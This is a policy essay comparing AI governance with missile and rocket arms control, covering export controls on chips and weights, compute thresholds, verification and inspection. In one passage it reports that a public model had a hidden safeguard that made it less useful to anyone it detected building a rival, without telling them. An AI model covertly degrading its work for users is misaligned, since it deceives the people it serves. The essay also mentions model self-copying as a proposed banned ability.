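In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model as two products. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5, the public version, has safeguards that pass questions on some topics, such as cybersecurity, to a weaker model. These safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Mythos 5 is the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, for a small group of organizations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure.

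Anthropic released an improved pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, on 1 September. Its *System Card* (2026) describes them as "two configurations" of one model. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain American organizations could use Mythos 5.1, for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

By Vaynman and Volpe's four attributes, the two products are about as hard to tell apart as two versions of a technology could be. They share the same weights and training. Anthropic could presumably run both in the same building and turn one into the other by changing its safeguards. Sokolski claimed that engineers could convert a launcher within hours, and the same claim would be reasonable for this model. The two versions differ in who may use them and for what, which satellite images can't show.

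Outsiders can learn something by testing the public version. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, writes that an outside testing firm needed only a day in July to work out why Fable 5 seemed to have got worse. The weights hadn't changed, but a safeguard was sending the hardest tasks to the weaker model. For the September pair, Anthropic published a gap of 5.1 points between the two versions on a test called Terminal-Bench. This is one blogger's account, and even if it is right, testing Fable doesn't reveal who has Mythos or what they ask it to do. Some safeguards are also hard for users to notice. iTnews reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* that Fable 5 had one that made the model less useful to anyone it detected building a rival, without telling them.

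Neither version is a weapon, and the two are distinguished by restricted and general use rather than military and civilian use. A government could still separate military from civilian use in the same way, by giving its armed forces a version with fewer safeguards. The arrangement depends on the company keeping the weights to itself, because anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's access rules.

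### Why Vaynman and Volpe expect limits to fail

Vaynman and Volpe predict that attempts to control military AI will meet "insurmountable challenges". They expect military and civilian systems to look the same from outside, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the software, so an inspector would have to examine how a system works. But armed forces and companies will use similar AI in many other systems, and an inspector who learned the weaknesses of one might learn those of the rest. Governments would therefore have to accept either an agreement they couldn't check or inspections that revealed too much about their other systems.

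They argue that rockets never posed both problems at once, because rockets had too few uses for inspections to reveal much beyond the rocket programme. The Americans did worry about warhead secrets, but AI would be worse because what an inspector learned could apply far outside one weapons programme.

The argument is persuasive about military AI, but the evidence for it is weaker than the word "insurmountable" implies. AI was not among the 24 technologies that Vaynman and Volpe studied, and their forecast appears only in the conclusion. Their selection rules might have excluded AI, because they left out technologies that merely support or improve weapons, such as electricity and stealth, and they describe AI as an enabling technology for many other capabilities. They also warned that states have little to gain from limiting such technologies, so the lack of agreements on them is weak evidence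 that technical obstacles are to blame.

An inspector may also not need to see inside a model. Hickey points out that testers can measure what a model can do, such as carrying out a cyberattack, without learning how its developer made it. This weakens the claim about secrecy for models already on sale, which anyone can test. Testing helps less with secret military models, because a government might refuse to reveal that its model can find an enemy's mobile nuclear launchers, or could show inspectors a weaker version than the one its forces use.

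Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments limit what states do with AI instead of what AI they have. They accept that others could then respond only after the damage was done. Such limits are easier to enforce for rockets, because everyone can see who launched one. Victims of computer attacks often can't tell who was responsible, as Hickey notes, so limits on behaviour would be harder to enforce for these attacks, the military use for which civilian AI needs the least conversion.

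### Limits that ignore purpose

All of this concerns agreements that restrict military AI and leave civilian AI alone. If an agreement instead limited every system above a certain size, inspectors would need to know how large a system was, but they could avoid the hardest question, which is what it was for. Similarly, under the Security Council's ban on North Korean launches, nobody had to establish what a rocket carried. This made the ban easy to check, but it didn't stop North Korea from launching rockets.

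Inspectors' ability to check such a limit on AI depends mainly on the chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes two fairly hopeful studies. In 2023 Mauricio Baker concluded that verifying limits on AI might become no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors had already managed, if governments concentrated on hardware and developed the methods early. Girish Sastry and his colleagues argued in 2024 that chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms, because they are physical objects and few companies can make them. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, produces the machines that print the most advanced chips.

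Rocket builders never depended on a single supplier like that, so in this respect AI may be easier to control than rockets were, at least for a time. But Sastry and his colleagues also saw weaknesses in controlling AI through chips. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect than uranium. And once someone publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without the chips that trained it.

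A limit on large systems would also miss many military uses. Hickey notes that armed forces often use older kinds of AI that need much less computing power, and expects them to run even general-purpose models on less advanced chips. Governments might therefore agree to cap the largest models, verify compliance, and still find drones with small models on the battlefield. The cap would make sense only if the main danger came from the largest systems.

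Inspectors in a data centre could also learn commercial secrets, though counting chips reveals less than reading software. The greater obstacle may be that a limit on all large AI systems would restrict civilian work too. The superpowers never accepted a comparable limit on their own launchers.

### What missile treaties might teach

Hickey is more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe about limits on military uses. He took his ideas from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. He has four suggestions for making military and civilian uses of AI easier to distinguish:

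- **Red lines.** Governments could ban particular abilities, such as a model making copies of itself.
- **Shared information.** They could let each other test their models under what he calls a Digital Treaty on Open Skies, after an agreement that allowed observation flights over military sites.
- **Better monitoring.** AI could help analysts combine satellite images, radio signals and other data to check what a country is doing.
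- **Limits on weapons.** Treaties could restrict the missiles, drones and other equipment that armed forces combine with AI.

Limits on weapons are the most practical of these, because inspectors can count missiles and drones, but such limits don't restrict the AI itself. Hickey concedes that it would be hard to confirm which model a weapon contains, since its owner can replace the software. A red line such as a ban on self-copying might be worth having, but it would apply equally to civilian and military models and so wouldn't help anyone tell them apart.

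Hickey also shows why general ability can make a country's intentions harder to read. In 2009 Vladimir Putin welcomed an American plan to rely on Aegis, a ship-based missile defence that could do little against Russia's long-range missiles. The system's limits helped Washington show that it was worried about Iran. That reassurance would be weaker if the system used software that had learned to predict the path of a medium-range missile, because the software might learn to do the same for a long-range one. But the interceptor missiles would still be too limited, so hardware can reassure an opponent even if the software is adaptable.

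The INF Treaty also shows how much inspectors gain from having something physical to measure. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked much the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American government laboratory, want AI researchers to help develop equivalent methods for AI, but say none exists yet. Researchers are trying to work out what the numbers inside a model do, but their methods can't yet give an answer that all experts would accept.

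Even a perfect method of that kind would not have distinguished Fable from Mythos, because Anthropic's two products have identical weights, whereas the SS-20 and SS-25 carried different warheads. Inspectors would have to examine the safeguards and the customer list instead. Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for formal limits and see more immediate promise in countries telling each other about their military AI research.

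### Is the comparison misleading?

Much of the debate compares AI with nuclear technology rather than rockets. The political scientist Michael Horowitz and the AI policy researcher Lauren Kahn reject that comparison in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and that no ingredient of AI is as easy to withhold as enriched uranium or plutonium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved advanced ones into China, and other countries may learn to make them. They add that even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually as it improves.

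Only the argument about uses applies fully to rockets. A rocket builder needs no rare material like uranium, and many countries can supply the parts. A missile's value also rises gradually with its range, payload and accuracy, so the MTCR's founders had to choose a threshold. Rockets are therefore a better guide than nuclear weapons to controlling AI exports. Horowitz and Kahn expect such controls to slow the spread of AI but not stop it completely, which is roughly what happened with rockets.

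They would rather build on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets standards for air travel. This approach suits uses where everyone gains from common rules, as airlines do from rules that prevent collisions. It does much less to restrain a government that wants to use AI against its enemies. The treaty that created ICAO covers civil aircraft and excludes military ones, so a similar body for AI could leave out the military uses that arms control is meant to limit.

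Dodge and Hochberg go further and oppose any arms control for AI. They write that one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". Fable and Mythos support that point. But Dodge and Hochberg also claim that nobody can inspect or cap computing power, while calling for strict American export controls on chips, including chips already sold. Officials who could trace chips well enough to enforce those controls could probably also help inspectors count them. Dodge and Hochberg's political argument is stronger. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, and making civilian and military uses easier to tell apart would not make a government want to comply.

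Another pessimist, Dasdan (2025), claims in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI compares badly on every point that helped agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons succeed, including how easily civilian and military uses can be separated. But those uses are hard to separate in nuclear technology too. The same plant can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, yet most countries accepted inspections. Dasdan's main recent evidence is the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Two countries already at war are unlikely to restrain themselves, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what rivals might agree to in peacetime.

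Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that a comparison can be useful even when the technologies differ greatly. It can supply concepts, widen the range of proposals that people take seriously, or show that a policy which worked before will probably fail this time. The comparison with rockets is useful in the last of these ways. Missiles and launchers became easier to tell apart as they matured, but Hickey expects AI's civilian and military abilities to become harder to separate as models grow more general. Governments that wait for AI to split into civilian and military kinds, as rockets did, may never see it happen unless armed forces come to need models that civilians have no use for.

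## Which rocket rules could work for AI?

Rocket rules suit AI best when they control physical goods or leave the technology with its owner. Governments can refuse to export AI chips much as they refuse to export rocket stages, and a company can sell access to a model without handing over its weights. A fixed capability threshold works less well because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. A ban on the largest training runs would need inspections that the leading AI countries have not accepted. Advance notices also achieve little if nobody can check them.

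Published work usually compares AI controls with nuclear or chemical ones. In the table, only the comparison between chip controls and supplier groups such as the MTCR comes from a published author. The others are inferred from how the rules work, though authors have proposed some of the AI measures.

| Rocket rule | AI counterpart | Position in late 2026 | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
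| Threshold of 500 kg and 300 km | Threshold of training compute | In force in the EU | Inference |
| Export refusals by a group of suppliers | Controls on chips and model weights | US chip controls in force, weights rule withdrawn | Published |
| Ban on launches whatever their purpose | Cap or halt on the largest training runs | Proposal only | Inference |
| Advance notice of launches | Notice of large training runs | Partly in force in the EU | Inference |
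| Launch services | Access to a model through a provider who keeps the weights | Common commercial practice | Inference |

### A capability threshold

Officials can apply the MTCR's threshold without knowing what a buyer intends. The closest equivalent for AI is a threshold for training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. The developer must then assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. This rule is milder than the MTCR's because exceeding the threshold brings extra duties but no presumption against selling the model.

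The rocket threshold remains meaningful because the physics doesn't change. Sending 500 kg over 300 km takes the same speed today as it did in 1987. But the compute needed for a given AI ability falls as researchers find better training methods. Suppose it halves every year for some dangerous ability. A model that takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train now would take 10²⁵, the EU threshold, in three years and half that in four. Regulators can lower the threshold, but each cut extends the rules to smaller companies and to more models that nobody considers dangerous.

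Training compute also measures the resources used to make a model, whereas the MTCR threshold measures what a rocket can do. A threshold based on tests, such as whether a model can break into a computer network unaided, would be closer to the MTCR's. But developers can improve a finished model by fine-tuning it or letting it work longer on each answer, so it could later exceed its test results. MTCR officials face a similar problem because a rocket's owner can reduce its payload to increase its range, but they can calculate the effect.

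Chips fit this kind of rule better than models do, because a chip doesn't get faster after it leaves the factory. US officials rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

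### Refusing to export chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) describes the policy as a "presumption of denial", the same term the MTCR uses. In January 2026, BIS relaxed the policy for some chips. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) lists the Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X among those it now reviews case by case, if the exporter meets security requirements. In MTCR terms, these chips moved from Category I treatment to Category II treatment.

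*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the 2022 controls the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime and proposes extending it through a treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement. The proposal is modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and mentions the MTCR only in a list of comparable arrangements. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likens chip controls to export controls on nuclear, chemical and biological materials, and also proposes that states secure model weights and sensitive research.

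Chip export controls are comparable to the MTCR because few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a refusal is hard for a buyer to get around. But MTCR members have to agree on changes to their rules, whereas the United States writes its chip rules alone and applies them to many chips that foreign companies make with American technology. It can therefore fix a loophole without waiting for other governments, but they have no vote on the rules.

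### Refusing to export weights

The United States also tried to control the models themselves. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that restricted chip exports worldwide and added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". "Closed-weight" means the developer has not published the weights. The control applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold.

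The rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, never had any practical effect. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the agency told its officials not to enforce it, according to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Industry, partners and allies had protested, according to the same firm's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). On 19 November 2026 BIS removed the entry for model weights from its control list. A new rule tightened the controls on chips the same day, so by late 2026 American policy relied on hardware controls.

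The nearest precedent for an agreement among several governments is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group founded in 1996 that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. In 2013 its members added "intrusion software", which is used to break into computers, to their control list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) calls this addition the closest precedent for multilateral export controls on a category of software.

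*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) cites the Wassenaar Arrangement's troubles with encryption and network-security tools as a lesson in what to avoid. It argues that AI resembles encryption because both are immaterial, run on ordinary hardware and have many legitimate uses. The comparison fully applies to algorithms and published models. It applies less to secret weights, because recreating a leading model's weights takes an enormous amount of computing, whereas a programmer can write an encryption program from a textbook.

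### What existing export law covers

Some AI models already need an export licence even though no control list names them. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann explains that governments can treat a model as "software" or as "technology", meaning the information needed to develop, make or use a product. Software needs a licence if a control list names it, or if it was "specially designed or modified" for a listed item. Technology needs one if it is "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. Software and information in the public domain are generally exempt, as is basic scientific research.

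These tests work for specialized models. If a company trained a model on labelled radar images to steer a particular missile, the labels alone would show what the model was for. Brockmann notes that many arms manufacturers prepare their own training data, which makes such cases easier to judge. Basic machine-learning algorithms usually fail the "required" test because they have many other uses.

The same gap leaves out general-purpose models, because their developers did not design them for any one product. Governments can still stop an export under "catch-all" controls, which cover unlisted goods meant for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under a UN arms embargo. But officials then have to know what the buyer intends, and the MTCR's founders tried to avoid having to judge intent by setting a threshold. Brockmann accepts that controls could not cover every transfer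 of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting trade and AI development.

Enforcement is also difficult because a company usually sends a model over a network, where no customs officer sees it. Authorities may need digital forensics to prove a violation, and some researchers don't realize that they are exporters at all. Brockmann recommends several changes:

- Governments should say which uses of AI trigger controls, for example in fully autonomous weapons.
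- They should explain how they interpret "required" and "specially designed".
- Wassenaar members or the EU could list particular sensitive technologies, such as facial recognition.
- Governments could extend military end-use controls to more high-risk buyers and destinations.

The guidance would be the easiest to produce because each government can write its own. New entries on the Wassenaar lists need consensus among the members, which include Russia. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) report in *Governing dual-use technologies* that Russia has blocked updates to the lists and that the group has no formal way to expel a member. The EU could act without Russia, but its list would bind only its own member states. None of these changes would do much about a model that a civilian company sells to everyone and an army also uses.

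### Banning the largest training runs

The Security Council banned North Korea's launches regardless of what the rockets carried. An AI equivalent would cap or halt the largest training runs regardless of what developers planned to do with the models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide system of this kind with a "pause button".

The launch ban and a cap on AI training differ most in whom they bind. The permanent members of the UN Security Council imposed the launch ban on a weak state and kept their own rockets. A training cap would mainly restrict American and Chinese companies, so the governments whose support it needed most would also give up the most. The proposed worldwide ban on missile flight tests faced the same obstacle.

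Inspectors would also have to identify the largest training runs, which is harder than spotting a launch. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors monitor precursors, the chemicals from which someone could make a weapon. AI inspectors could monitor chips in a similar way. The paper also warns that the nuclear inspection system took decades to build and still has gaps, while AI is improving much faster.

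A cap would become less effective as training methods improved, even if everyone obeyed it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore considers limits on the research itself. For example, inspectors might check whether the data a laboratory uses consists of computer code. As a backup, governments would try to stop the spread of AI systems that can do the forbidden research on their own. Anyone using such a system to evade the limits would need both its weights and unmonitored chips, so withholding either would be enough to stop them.

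Limits on AI research would go further than rocket controls ever did. Governments generally left published science alone, including the Scout reports that NASA sent to India. Research limits would also have to cover ideas that a few people can test and share by email. Of the possible AI rules, they are therefore the least like any that has worked for missiles.

### Announcing training runs

A developer in the EU must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, the notice can arrive before the run is finished. The United States briefly had a similar requirement. An order that President Biden signed in October 2023 required companies to report plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

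These notices go to a regulator, whereas subscribers to the Hague Code of Conduct notify one another. Launch notices help prevent false alarms, but nobody has to react to a training run in minutes, so the main benefit of announcing one would be to give other governments time to ask questions or prepare for what the model could do.

Other countries would also find a training notice harder to check than a launch notice. After a satellite launch they can look for the satellite, but they can't tell from a finished model how much compute went into it. Records of chips and electricity would help. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Such disclosures resemble the Hague Code's yearly declarations more than its launch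 notices.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows how badly declarations can fail without inspections. It was one of five arrangements for dual-use technology that Wasil and colleagues studied, though they did not study the MTCR. Since 1987, the convention's members have had to submit annual reports on laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks. The Soviet Union was running a secret biological weapons programme at the time, with more than 50,000 staff. Other governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

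Wasil and colleagues conclude that an AI agreement would need strong verification, perhaps including on-site inspections and chips that automatically report unauthorized use. They point to the nuclear and chemical inspectorates as models, but those examples are less reassuring than Wasil and colleagues suggest. An Iranian opposition group, not an inspector, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of a suspected site at 12 hours' notice, but none had done so when the paper was written.

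They also warn that inspections can expose commercial secrets, which they give as one reason the United States rejected a verification plan for biological weapons in 2001. They quote the American ambassador giving another reason, that a cheat could still have hidden work at undeclared sites. An AI inspectorate could have both problems, since a visit to a declared data centre might reveal a company's methods and still miss a military data centre elsewhere.

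### Selling the service and keeping the technology

A customer who uses an AI model over the internet doesn't receive the weights, just as a country that buys a satellite launch doesn't receive the rocket technology. The AI provider has more control than the launch company, because it can monitor requests and close an account at any time, while a launch company can't take back a satellite already in orbit. That control gives customers a reason to want their own models. France wanted its own rocket for a similar reason, after the United States put conditions on launching its Symphonie satellite.

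Selling access to a model while keeping its weights still lets useful knowledge out. A customer can train another model on a large number of the first model's answers, a method called distillation. The customer doesn't need the weights to do this, just as China didn't need an American rocket to benefit from the advice of Loral and Hughes. Distillation doesn't copy everything, and the customer still needs chips and a model to train. But a provider can't easily prevent it, because the provider sells the answers.

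Renting out chips resembles selling launches, but it gives the customer much more. A launch customer never gets the rocket, while a company that rents chips can train a model on them, download the weights and keep them after cancelling the contract.

American export rules long allowed companies to rent out remote use of AI chips, even to customers who could not buy them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity, because the provider sent the user no goods, software or technology. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips but could apparently rent them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest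 importers of AI chips.

BIS (2026) said the November 2026 rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose parent companies are based there. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, equates that threshold with about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips.

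WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, but a patient customer could still do a lot under it. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 750 H100s would perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, enough to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 13 months and 10²⁶ in almost 11 years. The rule would therefore keep a customer well behind the largest training runs but still allow serious AI work. To stop customers from splitting a large job, officials count together any data centres that operate as one pool.

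The rule also makes an exception based on purpose. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says no licence is needed if the data centre provides the computing only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products to shoppers, and the exporter reports the arrangement. The same chips could train a general-purpose model the next day, so the exception depends on how well the data centre checks its customers. If a foreign data centre won't give enough information about those checks, officials presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

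Holland & Knight report that the exporter must also consider whether a data centre's customer, even one from a permitted country, is training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one. The rule could therefore restrict access to finished models too, even when the weights stay with the provider.

BIS may not have the legal power to do all this. The agency had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, but Congress had not passed it. BIS also says that a 2023 rule on chips exported "for" a Chinese company already covered some of these rentals. Its earlier advice makes that hard to accept, at least for companies that relied on it.

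### What suppliers' clubs cost

Like the MTCR, chip controls divide countries into those that make the rules and those that have to follow them. The January 2025 rule failed partly because friendly governments objected to the group they were put in. Its narrower replacement has the same problem, since it requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies there. Brazil joined the MTCR in 1995 partly to escape this kind of treatment. Chip designers based in Israel, which the United States treated leniently over rockets, can't obtain one of the two kinds of approval that keep their production running smoothly.

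Countries denied a technology may respond by developing it themselves. India eventually built the rocket engine that Russia was barred from teaching it to make, and controls on AI chips give China a similar incentive. But China's progress in AI since 2022 is weak evidence of this effect, because China already had large AI companies and wanted its own chip industry.

A country that is behind its rival is also unlikely to sign an agreement that makes its disadvantage permanent. Hatz discusses the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. One of the studies she reviews argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. The United States and China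 have no comparable shared interest in AI yet.

Wasil and colleagues recommend giving outsiders a vote and something to gain. The International Atomic Energy Agency reserves 13 of its 35 board seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology and lets the other members elect the rest. The agency also helps members use nuclear technology peacefully. The MTCR gives non-members neither a vote nor help with their launchers.

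"Chips for Peace", an AI proposal that Hatz also describes, includes such a bargain. Participating states would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to states that stayed out. The proposal resembles "Rockets for Peace", but offers access to AI instead of space. AI suppliers could make the offer more cheaply, because serving one more user costs far less than launching one more satellite. A government that wanted AI for its clinics and tax offices might accept, but one that wanted to match the United States would still want its own chips and weights.
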